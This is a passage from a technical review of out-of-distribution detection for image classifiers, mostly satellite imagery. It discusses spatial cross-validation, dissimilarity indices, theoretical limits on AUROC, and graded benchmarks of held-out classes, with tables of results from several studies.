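
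Supporters of spatial cross-validation regard the higher figures as inflated, because the test points are not independent of their neighbours in the training data. Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues object in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy* (2021) that withholding whole areas makes the test harder than predicting the map. Spatial cross-validation tests only places far from the training points, even though most places on a map may lie near one.

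Wadoux and colleagues compared several ways of estimating a map's error, treating an existing map of forest biomass in the Amazon basin as the truth. They drew 500 training points, compared each estimate with the true error, and repeated this 500 times. Random cross-validation was almost unbiased when the points were spread evenly or at random, but too optimistic when they were clustered. Both forms of spatial cross-validation were too pessimistic in every case. They recommend testing on a separate random sample from the whole mapped area, which gives an unbiased estimate whether or not nearby places are alike.

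Linnenbrink and colleagues repeated and extended the simulation and propose a compromise as their preferred method. It chooses the parts so that the distances between test and training points match the distances between the places to be mapped and the training points. It gave reliable estimates for random, biased and clustered samples, but even this method was too optimistic when the model had to predict for an entirely new region.

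The right way to split the data depends on the intended use. *Forward-Facing Near-Infrared Adds Little to Colour for Farm-Machinery Traversability* (2026) keeps training and test sites apart because it measures transfer to an unseen site rather than map accuracy. *Fine-resolution land-use segmentation and synthetic image-label augmentation in the Kathmandu Valley* (2026) reports results from both random and spatial splits and treats them as bounds on the true performance.

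In *A comparison between geostatistical and machine learning models for spatio-temporal prediction* (2025), a study of air pollution, holding out spatial blocks increased the errors of all models but did not change the conclusions about their relative performance.

Each side of an OOD test split should match how people will use the network. The withheld region should be about as far from the training data as the places where people will use the network. The ID test images should come from new towns if users will map new towns within the training region, and from the training towns if they will stay there. Taking the ID images from training towns and the OOD images from another continent makes the test easiest.

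### The area of applicability

Instead of asking whether a place belongs to another region, one can ask how far the reported accuracy extends. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space*, define a model's area of applicability as the area where its cross-validation error holds on average. They designed the method for models that use a list of measured predictors, such as temperature and rainfall. It has four steps:

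1. Rescale each predictor to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the training data.
2. Multiply each predictor by its importance in the trained model. A difference of one standard deviation in a predictor with weight 3 then counts as much as three standard deviations in a predictor with weight 1.
3. Find the distance d from the new place to the most similar training point, and divide it by the average distance d̄ between all pairs of training points. The result is the dissimilarity index, DI = d / d̄.
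4. Calculate the index for every training point too, using only neighbours from other parts of the cross-validation. Set the threshold at the 95th percentile of these values, and exclude new places that exceed it.

In one example, the new place is 2.46 from its nearest training point and the average distance between training points is 2.29, so the index is 1.07. The new place therefore differs more from its nearest training point than two training points typically differ from each other. Current software sets the default threshold at the largest index value in the training data after removing outliers, according to Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues (2025) in *Estimation of local training data point densities*.

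The index resembles a nearest-neighbour OOD score with k = 1, but its threshold takes accuracy into account, which the usual OOD threshold does not. Meyer and Pebesma chose the 95th percentile because, in 972 simulations, it made the error inside the area of applicability match the cross-validation error. In a case study with simulated data for Europe, the cross-validation error was 0.08, and the true error was 0.07 inside the area and 0.38 outside it.

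The method also shows how the choice of cross-validation affects the area where an error estimate applies. With clustered training points, random cross-validation gave an error of 0.021 and spatial cross-validation gave 0.039. Random cross-validation only tests predictions close to training points, so its area was much smaller. The true errors inside the two areas were 0.024 and 0.043, so each estimate was roughly right for its own area. A low error estimate may therefore be accurate but apply to very little of the map.

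Measuring the distance to only the nearest training point can mislead, since one isolated point makes its surroundings look familiar. Schumacher and colleagues propose counting all training points within the threshold distance. When they mapped the number of plant species in South America, parts of the western Amazon had a low dissimilarity index but very few similar training points.

Image classifiers have no short list of predictors with known importance. The network's feature vector is a natural substitute, and using it results in the distance scores of Kuan and Mueller. Tying the threshold to the measured error would still be useful with those scores.

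### Flagged regions and classification errors

As with a changed sensor, flagging images from a new region is useful mainly if the classifier makes more mistakes on them. Gawlikowski and colleagues suggest that rejecting uncertain images from new regions could improve classification performance. This works only if the detector rejects a higher share of wrong predictions than of correct ones.

For each country in the field-boundary data, Ekim and colleagues compared the skewness of the detector's scores on training patches with the network's F1 score on test patches. Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is, and F1 is a combined measure of missed and false detections. The researchers interpreted high skewness as a sign of confident decisions and low skewness as a sign of uncertainty or OOD data. Portugal, Cambodia and Vietnam had both low skewness and poor performance.

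The fit was weak, with an R² of 0.16 (a correlation of 0.4) across 21 countries and regions. If there were no relationship, a correlation at least that strong would occur about 7% of the time. Other differences between countries may matter more. For example, small fields are hard to outline at 10 metres per pixel even when the training data includes similar landscapes.

In an example run with a network trained on images of Hurricane Matthew and tested on images of the Mexico earthquake, TARDIS separated the two sets almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. The network's accuracy on the Mexican images was still 76.9%, so rejecting them all would have discarded many correct predictions. Ekim and colleagues attribute the network's weak performance partly to the shift and partly to their own change to the task. They don't report its accuracy on in-distribution images, so the size of the drop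 is unknown.

Distance from the training data predicted errors better in the simulations of Schumacher and colleagues, which covered only places inside the area of applicability. When they predicted errors from the dissimilarity index and compared them with the true errors, R² was 0.57 for randomly placed training points and 0.40 for clustered ones. Counting similar training points raised it to 0.74 and 0.71. The simulated values depended entirely on the available predictors. Schumacher and colleagues expect a weaker relationship when important predictors are missing, as they often are in practice.

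*OT on the Map* (Zhang, Betti and colleagues, 2026) measures the distance between real geographic regions with optimal transport, which finds how to turn one set of points into another with the least total movement. These distances, which include geographic information, effectively predicted how hard it is to transfer a model between regions, and users can compute them without task labels. This supports using distance to decide where to collect data or expect poor results, but it does not show which images within a region the model will get wrong.

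*Transferability and operational reliability of a Prithvi crop classification foundation model* (2026) tested a crop-mapping network on three continents and found a less regular pattern. The network's developers had fine-tuned it on US data. Mean overall accuracy fell with distance from that data, but measures that weight each class equally did not follow the same order, so the mix of crops may explain part of the apparent effect of distance. Accuracy also varied widely among places with the same reference map, so distance alone would be a poor predictor of accuracy at any one of them.

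Region splits would be more informative if evaluators reported accuracy separately for flagged and accepted images. Suppose a network classifies 800 of 1,000 images from a new region correctly, and the detector flags 500 of them. If the flagged images include 100 of the 200 errors, accuracy on the accepted images is still 80%, so the detector has removed half the images without improving accuracy. If they include 150 errors, accuracy on the accepted images rises to 90%. The AUROC for separating the new region from the old one could be the same in both cases.

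## Whether data from the same domain are harder to detect than data from another

Most of the tests so far used near-OOD data. Researchers usually expect these to be harder to detect than far-OOD data because they have more in common with the ID data. Overlap between ID and OOD data limits every detector, but in some experiments the far-OOD data were harder to detect, and changing only the detector reversed which of the two was harder.

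### How overlap limits every detector

Suppose 80% of the ID images and 80% of the OOD images cannot be told apart, while the other 20% of each group are distinctive. If one ID image and one OOD image are picked at random, both come from the indistinguishable part 64% of the time, and in those pairs the OOD image scores higher only half the time. Even if a detector ranks all the remaining pairs correctly, its AUROC is 0.36 + 0.32, or 0.68.

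The general limit depends on the total variation distance d between ID and OOD data. This is the largest gap that any rule can produce between the share of OOD images it flags and the share of ID images it flags. It is 0 for identical groups, 1 for groups with no overlap and 0.2 in the example. A detector that flags a share x of the ID images can therefore flag at most x + d of the OOD images, and never more than all of them. AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the second share against the first, so

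AUROC ≤ ∫₀^(1−d) (x + d) dx + ∫_(1−d)^1 1 dx = (1 − d²)/2 + d = 1/2 + d − d²/2

The limit is 0.68 for d = 0.2 and 0.98 for d = 0.8. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) gives the same formula for the AUROC of the best possible detector. The formula is exact in the example above, but in general the best detector may score lower.

Overlap affects FPR95 more. A threshold that accepts 95% of ID images flags the other 5%, so it can flag at most a fraction 0.05 + d of the OOD images. FPR95 is therefore at least 0.95 − d, which is 0.75 for d = 0.2 and 0.15 for d = 0.8.

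Normal distributions give a more realistic example. Suppose ID and OOD scores both follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, and the OOD mean is s standard deviations higher. The difference between a random OOD score and a random ID score then has a mean of s and a standard deviation of √2, so

AUROC = Φ(s / √2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The total variation distance between the scores is 2Φ(s/2) − 1.

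| Separation s | Distance d | Upper limit on AUROC | Actual AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.09 |

A detector can score low on near-OOD data even when the images themselves barely overlap. Processing an image cannot add information, so the distance d between two groups of images can only stay the same or shrink as they pass through a network. People easily tell a lake from a car park, so d is close to 1 for those images, whatever a detector's AUROC. The overlap may arise inside the network, as it did for EuroSAT's Highway class, which some layers separated far better than others. In So2Sat LCZ42, some of the overlap is probably in the images, because even experts were often unsure of the class.

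### Learning from ID data alone

A detector trained only on ID data also has no information about how the OOD data will differ. Suppose half the ID images show fields and half show towns, and all images of each kind look identical. If every OOD image looks like a field, the best detector gives fields the higher OOD score and reaches an AUROC of 0.75. If every OOD image looks like a town instead, the same detector has an AUROC of 0.25. The ID data are identical in both cases, so no amount of them will show which detector to use.

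Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove general results of this kind in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends their 2022 paper *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* They call detection learnable if a single algorithm, given only ID data, approaches the best achievable result as the data grow, for every combination of ID and OOD distributions under consideration. They show that detection is not learnable when the ID and OOD distributions may overlap freely.

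Fang and colleagues find that, even when in-distribution and out-of-distribution data do not overlap, detection with fully connected neural networks is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition, but there are so many possible images that meeting it does little to show that a training set of realistic size is enough.

Fang and colleagues' theory supports the usual order in one respect. Detection is learnable for images when the OOD data clearly differ from the ID data in both meaning and style, which is how they define far-OOD data. "Learnable" means that a suitable algorithm exists, but any particular detector may still fail. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

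*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) reaches a more positive result under a weaker definition of learning. Under that definition, detection is possible when ID and OOD data don't overlap and the ID data fill a convex region, meaning that every point between two ID points is also ID. Some class splits probably violate this condition. In one random split of UC Merced, for example, dense and sparse housing were ID classes while medium-density housing was OOD.

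### Adjacent OOD data

Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, use "adjacent OOD" for unseen classes that may share most of their features with the ID data, such as an unfamiliar expression on a familiar face. They create such data by withholding random classes from one dataset, so the random splits of AID and UC Merced would count as adjacent. They reserve "near-OOD" for less similar pairs, such as CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but the definition used here also includes adjacent data.

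They withheld a quarter of the classes from datasets of facial expressions, car models and dishes, and repeated this with three random splits. The table shows AUROC for some of their detectors.

| Detector | Training | Faces | Cars | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | With class labels | 0.708 | 0.692 | 0.788 |
| Nearest neighbours, SimCLR features | Without labels | 0.520 | 0.525 | 0.611 |
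| Diffusion inpainting, LPIPS | Without labels | 0.547 | 0.538 | 0.529 |
| CLIPN, "agree to differ" score | On captioned web images | 0.442 | 0.811 | 0.849 |

SimCLR trains a network to match altered copies of the same image. On the face dataset, a network can do this by recognising the person and ignoring the expression. Yang, Yu and Desell use the term "label blindness" for this problem, in which features learned without labels may contain no information about the classes a detector has to separate. The same type of detector did well on their far-OOD tests, so the usual pattern, in which data from the same domain are harder to detect, held strongly for detectors trained without labels.

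CLIPN did well on cars and food but worse than chance on faces. Yang, Yu and Desell attribute this to the captions it was trained on, which often give the make and model of a car but may use "angry" for a picture of a fist. Its success on cars also shows that the images contain enough information to separate many of the withheld car models, even though the label-free detectors were close to chance.

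Yang, Yu and Desell also prove that a finite random training set always leaves some chance of meeting an unseen class later. That chance may be negligible. With two equally common classes, 1,000 random images would almost never miss one. More practically, they argue that real datasets are not random samples. A collection of disease images made today, for example, cannot include diseases that appear in the future.

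### Rural scenes, food and everyday objects

Dimitrić and colleagues trained a network on the urban classes of NWPU-RESISC45 in four ways, with or without augmentation (random changes to the training images) and with a constant or a falling learning rate. They tested each trained network on both a near-OOD set, the rural classes of the same dataset, and far-OOD sets, which contained photographs of food and of objects in ten ImageNet classes. The table shows AUROC for both detectors.

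| Training | Detector | Rural scenes | Food | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Nearest neighbours | 0.901 | 0.985 | 0.942 |
| Basic | Softmax | 0.859 | 0.875 | 0.844 |
| Augmentation | Nearest neighbours | 0.925 | 0.991 | 0.965 |
| Augmentation | Softmax | 0.883 | 0.862 | 0.845 |
| Falling learning rate | Nearest neighbours | 0.964 | 0.995 | 0.983 |
| Falling learning rate | Softmax | 0.920 | 0.936 | 0.921 |
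| Both | Nearest neighbours | 0.958 | 0.997 | 0.990 |
| Both | Softmax | 0.913 | 0.927 | 0.914 |

The network trained with both changes classified urban scenes most accurately, at 95.3%. The nearest-neighbour detector using its features followed the usual order, with rural scenes clearly hardest. But for the network trained with augmentation alone, softmax confidence separated rural scenes best and everyday objects worst. Dimitrić and colleagues write that both types of detector did noticeably better on images from outside remote sensing. That is true of the nearest-neighbour detector in all eight comparisons, but softmax confidence did worse on those images in three and almost the same in two more.

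The results include no measure of spread over repeated runs, so some of the smaller reversals may be chance. The FPR95 figures for the network trained with augmentation differ more, at 0.63 for rural scenes, 0.73 for food and 0.75 for objects. The difference between detectors fits Kuan and Mueller's argument that softmax confidence mostly reflects distance from the boundary between classes.

The number of neighbours, k, also affects which data are harder to detect. With the most accurate network and k = 1, AUROC was 0.948 for rural scenes and 0.990 for objects. With k = 200, AUROC was 0.965 for rural scenes and 0.970 for objects, and by FPR95 the objects had become slightly harder to detect than the rural scenes (0.18 against 0.17).

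The near-OOD set is also very mixed. Clouds, sea ice and deserts look nothing like urban scenes, but sparse housing probably resembles the medium-density housing in the ID data. Graded benchmarks are designed to show such differences.

### When the ID images have changed too

The lowest scores in the study came from PatternNet, another collection of aerial images. With the most accurate network and the nearest-neighbour detector, the same pair used for the rural scenes, the AUROC was only 0.867. But in this test both the ID and OOD images came from PatternNet, while all the training images still came from NWPU-RESISC45.

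A PatternNet harbour may be farther from the training images than an NWPU-RESISC45 harbour, and so look more like OOD data. As with a change of sensor, an equal rise in all the scores would not affect AUROC. AUROC falls when the ID scores rise more than the OOD scores or become more spread out. Under the two-normal model, an AUROC of 0.958 corresponds to a separation of 2.4 standard deviations, and 0.867 to 1.6.

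PatternNet's OOD classes may also be harder to detect, since they include parking spaces, runway markings and closed roads, while its ID classes include parking lots, runways and freeways. Testing the original urban images against PatternNet's OOD classes, and PatternNet's ID images against the original rural scenes, would show how much each change contributes.

### Datasets with different resolutions

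In the one test where Gawlikowski and colleagues mixed datasets, with UC Merced as ID data, the coarser So2Sat LCZ42 was easier to detect than AID. This seems to fit the usual pattern, in which more distant data are easier to detect, if So2Sat LCZ42 counts as the more distant dataset. It would under Ekim and colleagues' scheme, because it comes from a different platform. An evaluator who classifies datasets by subject could call all three near, since they all show land from above.

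But swapping the test sets also swapped the training OOD sets, and Gawlikowski and colleagues expected the similarity between the ID data and the training OOD set to matter greatly in a mixture of datasets. A network that trains on AID as OOD data has to learn fine differences between AID and UC Merced, which may also help it reject much coarser images. Training with a fourth dataset as OOD data, then testing on both AID and So2Sat LCZ42, would show whether So2Sat LCZ42 is easier to detect in itself.

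AID and UC Merced also share some classes, such as dense housing. Unless Gawlikowski and colleagues removed the shared classes, a detector would have to reject images that the classifier might label correctly in order to score perfectly.

### Three definitions of OOD in one flood dataset

Le Bellier and Audebert (2024), in *Detecting Out-Of-Distribution Earth Observation Images with Diffusion Models*, used SpaceNet 8, which pairs satellite images from before and after floods in Germany and Louisiana. They defined OOD data in three ways:

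- Images taken after the flood, when the ID images show the same region before it.
- Images with a visible flood, when the ID images may come from before or after the event but show no flood.
- Images from the other region, with only pre-flood images on both sides.

They describe the two flood tests as near-OOD and the change of region as classical OOD detection. All the images come from the same company's satellites, so none of the three tests is far-OOD in the sense used here. The comparison is still useful because the order of difficulty changes completely from one detector to another.

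Some of their detectors use a segmentation network, which labels roads and buildings pixel by pixel. Others measure how well a model reconstructs an image, on the assumption that it makes larger errors on unfamiliar ones. Their new method, ODEED, uses a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images. It has three steps:

1. Convert the image into a partly noisy version by following an equation derived from the model. The equation contains no randomness, so each image has exactly one noisy version.
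2. Follow the equation backwards to reconstruct the image.
3. Measure the difference between the original and the reconstruction, either pixel by pixel with the mean squared error (MSE) or with LPIPS, which is closer to human judgements of similarity.

With a perfect model and exact calculation, ODEED would reconstruct in-distribution images perfectly. Le Bellier and Audebert trained a separate model for each region, using only pre-flood images. The table shows AUROC, where G stands for Germany and L for Louisiana.

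| Detector | Before/after, G | Before/after, L | Flood visible, G | Flood visible, L | Other region, G | Other region, L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.526 | 0.411 | 0.674 | 0.610 | 0.698 | 0.477 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.519 | 0.764 | 0.701 | 0.543 | 0.936 | 0.809 |
| Autoencoder, MSE | 0.284 | 0.263 | 0.579 | 0.685 | 0.849 | 0.283 |
| ODEED, MSE | 0.656 | 0.690 | 0.836 | 0.869 | 0.412 | 0.609 |
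| ODEED, LPIPS | 0.879 | 0.945 | 0.753 | 0.641 | 0.543 | 0.683 |

For Germany, the nearest-neighbour detector was close to chance on the before/after test but good at detecting the other region. ODEED with LPIPS showed the reverse. Le Bellier and Audebert suggest that LPIPS was the better distance measure on the before/after test because the whole image had changed, while MSE was better at finding floods that cover only part of an image.

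They suspect that ODEED did poorly on the change of region because the diffusion model can also reconstruct images from elsewhere. In another experiment, they tested each region's model on the other region and found that it still separated pre-flood from post-flood images. AUROC with LPIPS fell from 0.879 to 0.840 in Germany and stayed almost the same in Louisiana. Reconstruction errors rose for both ID and OOD images, so the threshold would have to change.

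Reconstruction error also depends on how detailed an image is, which probably explains the autoencoder's results on the change of region. If a score depended only on detail, swapping the ID and OOD regions would change an AUROC of a to 1 − a, so the two would average 0.5. The autoencoder's scores of 0.849 and 0.283 average 0.57, so most of its success with Germany may come from one region being easier to reconstruct. ODEED averages 0.61 with LPIPS and 0.51 with MSE, while the nearest-neighbour detector averages 0.87. Averaging the AUROCs from both directions is a simple way to check whether a detector responds to unfamiliar regions or to detail.

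The flood tests have a similar problem. The autoencoder's AUROC was below 0.3 on both before/after tests, so it usually reconstructed the post-flood images better. In a preliminary test on cloudy images, average brightness had a higher AUROC than a diffusion model with MSE (0.883 against 0.851), although brightness had a worse FPR95. Le Bellier and Audebert do not report a brightness baseline for the floods, so it is unclear how much of ODEED's success there requires a diffusion model.

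The results for visible floods are less certain than the others. An image counted as flooded only if it contained a flooded road or building, so images of flooded fields could end up in the ID data. The German test also seems to have had only about 15 flooded images, since nearly all its FPR95 values are multiples of one fifteenth. With so few, an AUROC of 0.836 would have a standard error of about 0.06.

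### Why a network trained on one domain may miss others

A satellite-image classifier never has to decide whether its input is a satellite image. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, argue that training on a single domain therefore removes the information that would expose far-OOD data. They divide an image x into class features, which determine its label y, and domain features, which show what kind of image it is. They assume that the two are independent and that training minimises

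L = I(x; z) − β I(z; y)

Here z is the network's representation of the image, β is a constant, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. The first term penalises storing information about the image, and the second rewards storing information about the label. Within one domain, domain features reveal nothing about the label, so storing them increases the penalty without increasing the reward. Yang, Kar and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, the best representation contains no information about domain features.

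This could reverse the usual order. Suppose near-OOD images differ from ID images by 2 standard deviations in a class feature, while food photographs differ from ID images by 5 in a domain feature but only 0.5 in the class feature. A detector that used both features would separate the food photographs from ID images almost perfectly. If the network keeps only the class feature, AUROC is 0.92 for the near-OOD images and 0.64 for the food photographs.

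Yang, Kar and colleagues tested this on 11 datasets, each from a single domain. In each of five random splits, they withheld a third of the classes as near-OOD data. Their far-OOD data included digits, textures, everyday photographs and chest X-rays. The table shows the EuroSAT results for ResNet50. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's features are from the ID data, allowing for how much the features normally vary in each direction.

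| Detector | AUROC, near | AUROC, far | FPR95, near | FPR95, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.893 | 0.891 | 0.413 | 0.498 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.883 | 0.929 | 0.484 | 0.313 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.884 | 0.973 | 0.514 | 0.137 |

Softmax confidence was worse at detecting images from other domains than unseen EuroSAT classes when measured by FPR95, but almost the same on both when measured by AUROC. With both distance scores on the same network, images from other domains were easier to detect, as is usual, so the network must have kept some domain information. At least part of the failure comes from the softmax score, which does not use that information.

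Yang, Kar and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may not compress their inputs completely and that they did not measure mutual information directly. A good detection score proves that a representation contains domain information, but a poor score may only mean that the detector uses that information badly. The theorem also covers only what a network keeps when it processes images like those in training, not how it responds to kinds of input absent from training. Even complete compression would therefore not guarantee that the network represents a photograph of soup much as it represents its training images.

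The reversal is also rarer than one might expect from the theory. EuroSAT is the only one of the 11 datasets on which softmax confidence with ResNet50 had a worse FPR95 for far-OOD than for near-OOD data. Its average AUROC over ten datasets, excluding one outlier, was 0.783 for near-OOD and 0.874 for far-OOD data. With a fine-tuned DINOv2, softmax confidence detected far-OOD data better on EuroSAT too, with an AUROC of 0.943, compared with 0.873 for near-OOD data.

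Far-OOD sets differ greatly in how hard they are to detect. For a network trained on images of colon tissue, the softmax FPR95 was 0.03 for chest X-rays, 0.59 for unseen tissue classes and 0.96 for textures. Even the simple softmax score worked well on the chest X-rays, which were much easier to detect than the textures although they are also medical images. Yang, Kar and colleagues cite an FPR95 of 0.41 for chest X-rays as evidence that detectors fail on nearby domains, but that figure comes from another detector, ReAct.

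Their remedy is to filter images before the usual detector examines them. The filter compares each image's DINOv2 features, taken before any fine-tuning, with those of the training images and rejects the image if it is farther away than 99% of them. Averaged over ten datasets with ResNet50, adding the filter to the nearest-neighbour detector cut the far-OOD FPR95 from 0.258 to 0.025 and left the near-OOD figure almost unchanged, at 0.64. The unmodified DINOv2 features alone gave an AUROC of 0.996 on far-OOD data but only 0.651 on near-OOD data.

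The filter works less well when the training data are varied. In a dataset of rocks, which includes what appears to be a marble countertop, outliers raised the threshold so much that the far-OOD FPR95 was still 0.525. Lowering the cut-off from 99% to 98% reduced the FPR95 to 0.279 but rejected more ID images.

### When the usual order holds

Near-OOD data are most reliably harder to detect than far-OOD data when they closely resemble the ID classes and the detector measures distance in features that still distinguish domains. The ID test images should also come from the same source as the training images, since a shift in the ID data can lower the score whatever the OOD data are. With softmax confidence, near-OOD data are less reliably harder to detect, even on the same networks. Reconstruction error may be more closely related to the amount of detail in an image than to its domain.

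The detector can also matter more than the distance between domains. Karzanov and Detyniecki withheld dog breeds that resemble the ones in training and reported AUROCs from 0.405 to 0.996, depending on the method. Some of that range may come from differences in set-up. The energy score and the largest logit usually rank images similarly, but the energy score had an AUROC of 0.884 without special training, while the largest logit had 0.584.

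Karzanov and Detyniecki consider far-OOD tests unrealistic and expect similar but unseen classes to cause more serious failures. Yang, Kar and colleagues answer the general objection that inputs from another domain are rare by pointing to errors in data pipelines, such as a chest X-ray that reaches a tissue classifier because of a wrong label. The mix of inputs depends on the system, so its users should weight near-OOD and far-OOD results by how often they expect each kind. If 90% of the OOD inputs come from unseen classes and 10% from other domains, an AUROC of 0.80 on the first group and 0.99 on the second gives an overall AUROC of 0.82. The unweighted average is 0.90.

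## Grading held-out classes by difficulty and checking their labels

OOD classes labelled "near" vary widely in difficulty, as the mixed rural scenes in the tests by Dimitrić and colleagues showed. Some evaluators therefore sort OOD classes into several grades of difficulty, using expert judgement, the meaning of the class names or the scores of the model under test. The hardest grades contain the classes closest to the ID data, where labels are also most likely to be wrong.

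### Hierarchies and expert judgement

For OpenEarthSensing, Xiang and colleagues divided the 189 classes of their main satellite source into 94 ID classes, 48 "easy" OOD classes and 47 "hard" ones. Hard classes are closer in meaning to the ID data than easy ones. The classes belong to ten broad categories, such as infrastructure, and the researchers considered both coarse and fine classes when judging closeness. Each OOD grade has more than 15,000 images, enough for precise scores.

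In their main results, however, Xiang and colleagues average the easy and hard classes into one near-OOD AUROC and report a separate far-OOD AUROC for everyday photographs of scenes.

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *ICONIC-444*, report four grades separately. They photographed small objects falling through a prototype food-sorting machine, against a blue backlight, and collected more than 3.1 million images in 444 classes. The ID data are 7 almond classes, 12 wheat varieties, 29 kinds of seeds and kernels, or 324 undamaged foods, depending on the task. Each task has four OOD sets:

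- Near-OOD images show food from classes outside the task.
- Far-OOD images show other objects that fell through the same machine, such as glass and stones.
- Extreme-OOD images are photographs and textures from four public collections, including ImageNet.
- Synthetic-OOD images imitate 25 kinds of fault, such as camera failures and transmission errors.

The table gives averages over the four tasks, two network types and three training runs. GRAM uses activations from many layers and compares how their channels vary together.

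| Detector | AUROC, near | AUROC, far | AUROC, extreme | AUROC, synthetic | FPR95, near | FPR95, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.881 | 0.940 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.357 | 0.000 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.843 | 0.925 | 0.963 | 0.940 | 0.438 | 0.189 |
| Softmax confidence | 0.799 | 0.859 | 0.810 | 0.777 | 0.688 | 0.572 |
| Energy score | 0.776 | 0.847 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.598 | 0.555 |

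All 22 detectors in the comparison had a higher AUROC on far-OOD than on near-OOD images. But ten of them, including the energy score, had a lower AUROC on the extreme set than on the near set. The extreme images should be easy to detect, since a rule that checked for a blue background would probably reject most of them. Nobody reports such a rule as a baseline, so it is unclear how much of GRAM's perfect score requires more than recognising the background.

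Single classes from different grades can be similarly hard to detect. With almonds as ID data, GRAM had an FPR95 of 0.934 for rye flakes (near-OOD) and 0.906 for wood pellets (far-OOD). Krumpl and colleagues note that people can easily tell wood pellets from almonds. The near set is also very broad. For the wheat task, it contains rye and barley, but also coffee, beans and sweets.

The far set differs in image quality as well as content. The machine's lighting and camera settings suit food, so glass and other non-food items can come out overexposed or full of reflections. Krumpl and colleagues accept this because a real sorting machine would produce the same effects. They also tuned detectors on six non-food classes, which may have helped on the far set more than on the near set.

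### Similarity of meaning

A hierarchy is less useful when the ID and OOD classes come from datasets with different naming schemes. In *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues (2024) compared class names using WordNet, a database that links English words by meaning. Their classifier recognises 365 kinds of place, and most of their OOD images come from ImageNet, whose classes are mainly objects. They argue that an image should not count as OOD just because it comes from a different dataset. If the classifier labels a picture of a mountain tent "campsite", the label is acceptable and a detector should not reject the image.

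They scored the similarity of two classes by averaging three measures of how closely WordNet connects them. The simplest is the inverse of the shortest path between the two concepts. Depending on the similarity threshold, 56, 90 or 140 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes counted as ID. They also labelled the classes by hand and found 356 that matched a place or showed an object typical of one, which they counted as ID.

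The table gives AUROC for three of the six detectors. OODL trains a separate classifier on features from one layer of the network, using only in-distribution (ID) data.

| OOD data | Softmax confidence | Largest logit | OODL |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.948 | 0.990 | 0.998 |
| ImageNet, without classes shared by name | 0.644 | 0.698 | 0.713 |
| ImageNet, 56 classes moved to ID by WordNet | 0.640 | 0.689 | 0.709 |
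| ImageNet, 140 classes moved to ID by WordNet | 0.623 | 0.663 | 0.695 |
| ImageNet and SUN397, labelled by hand | 0.696 | 0.759 | 0.675 |

OODL had the best AUROC of the six detectors on the first four tests and the worst on the last. Recalcati and colleagues conclude that a detector's measured quality depends on the benchmark. It is unclear how much of the reversal comes from the labels, because the last test also added SUN397, a collection of scene photographs that makes up 63% of the test's ID images. Applying both kinds of label to the same ImageNet images would separate the effect of the labels from that of the added photographs.

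Each way of labelling has a weakness. WordNet's paths do not capture the link between an object and its usual setting, such as a bed and a bedroom. One of the three similarity measures has no fixed upper limit, and Recalcati and colleagues excluded such measures from a later analysis because they could dominate an average.

The scene classifier assigned most dogs to veterinary offices or kennels, apparently making little use of the background. If the evaluator labels dogs as ID by hand, the detector gets credit when the classifier is confident but wrong.

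Neither method measures visual similarity. The classifier labelled towers, lighthouses and telescopes as bank vaults because of their round shapes, although the words have little in common. In satellite images, a river and a highway can both look like thin lines across fields, so a scale based on meaning could grade one as an easy OOD class for a network trained on the other.

### Grading by a model's scores

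A classifier's errors can be used to measure visual similarity. Winkens (2020), in *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, introduced an early measure of this kind, the confusion log probability. It expresses how similar an ID dataset and an OOD dataset are, based on the probability that a classifier confuses OOD data with ID data. *Contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection* (2022) uses a hand-chosen value of 6.5 to separate near from far OOD data. If 6.5 is the absolute value of a natural logarithm, it corresponds to a confusion probability of about 0.0015. The measure gives one value for a whole pair of datasets, so it doesn't show which classes are hard.

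Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet*, grade the OOD classes separately for each model. They tested 525 ImageNet classifiers, with OOD classes from ImageNet-21k, a larger collection that includes the original 1,000 classes. The method has five steps:

1. For each OOD class, average the model's confidence over 150 images. A high average means that the model tends to accept the class as ID.
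2. Sort the classes from the lowest average to the highest.
3. Slide a window along the list, one class at a time. The window holds as many classes as the ID data do, which is 1,000 for ImageNet.
4. Take the windows at the 0th, 10th, 20th and further percentiles up to the 100th. These are severity levels 0 to 10.
5. Measure AUROC at each level with 50 other images from every class in the window.

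Suppose a network knows only two classes, forest and housing, and its average confidence on six OOD classes is 0.58 for glaciers, 0.62 for lakes, 0.70 for deserts, 0.78 for pasture, 0.88 for industrial sites and 0.94 for orchards. The window holds two classes, so it has 6 − 2 + 1 = 5 positions:

| Window | Average confidence | Percentile | Severity level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glacier, lake | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
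| Lake, desert | 0.66 | 25 | – |
| Desert, pasture | 0.74 | 50 | 5 |
| Pasture, industrial site | 0.83 | 75 | – |
| Industrial site, orchard | 0.91 | 100 | 10 |

With so few classes, only three of the eleven levels match a window exactly. The evaluator would then compute three AUROCs, using new images of glaciers and lakes for level 0, deserts and pasture for level 5, and industrial sites and orchards for level 10.

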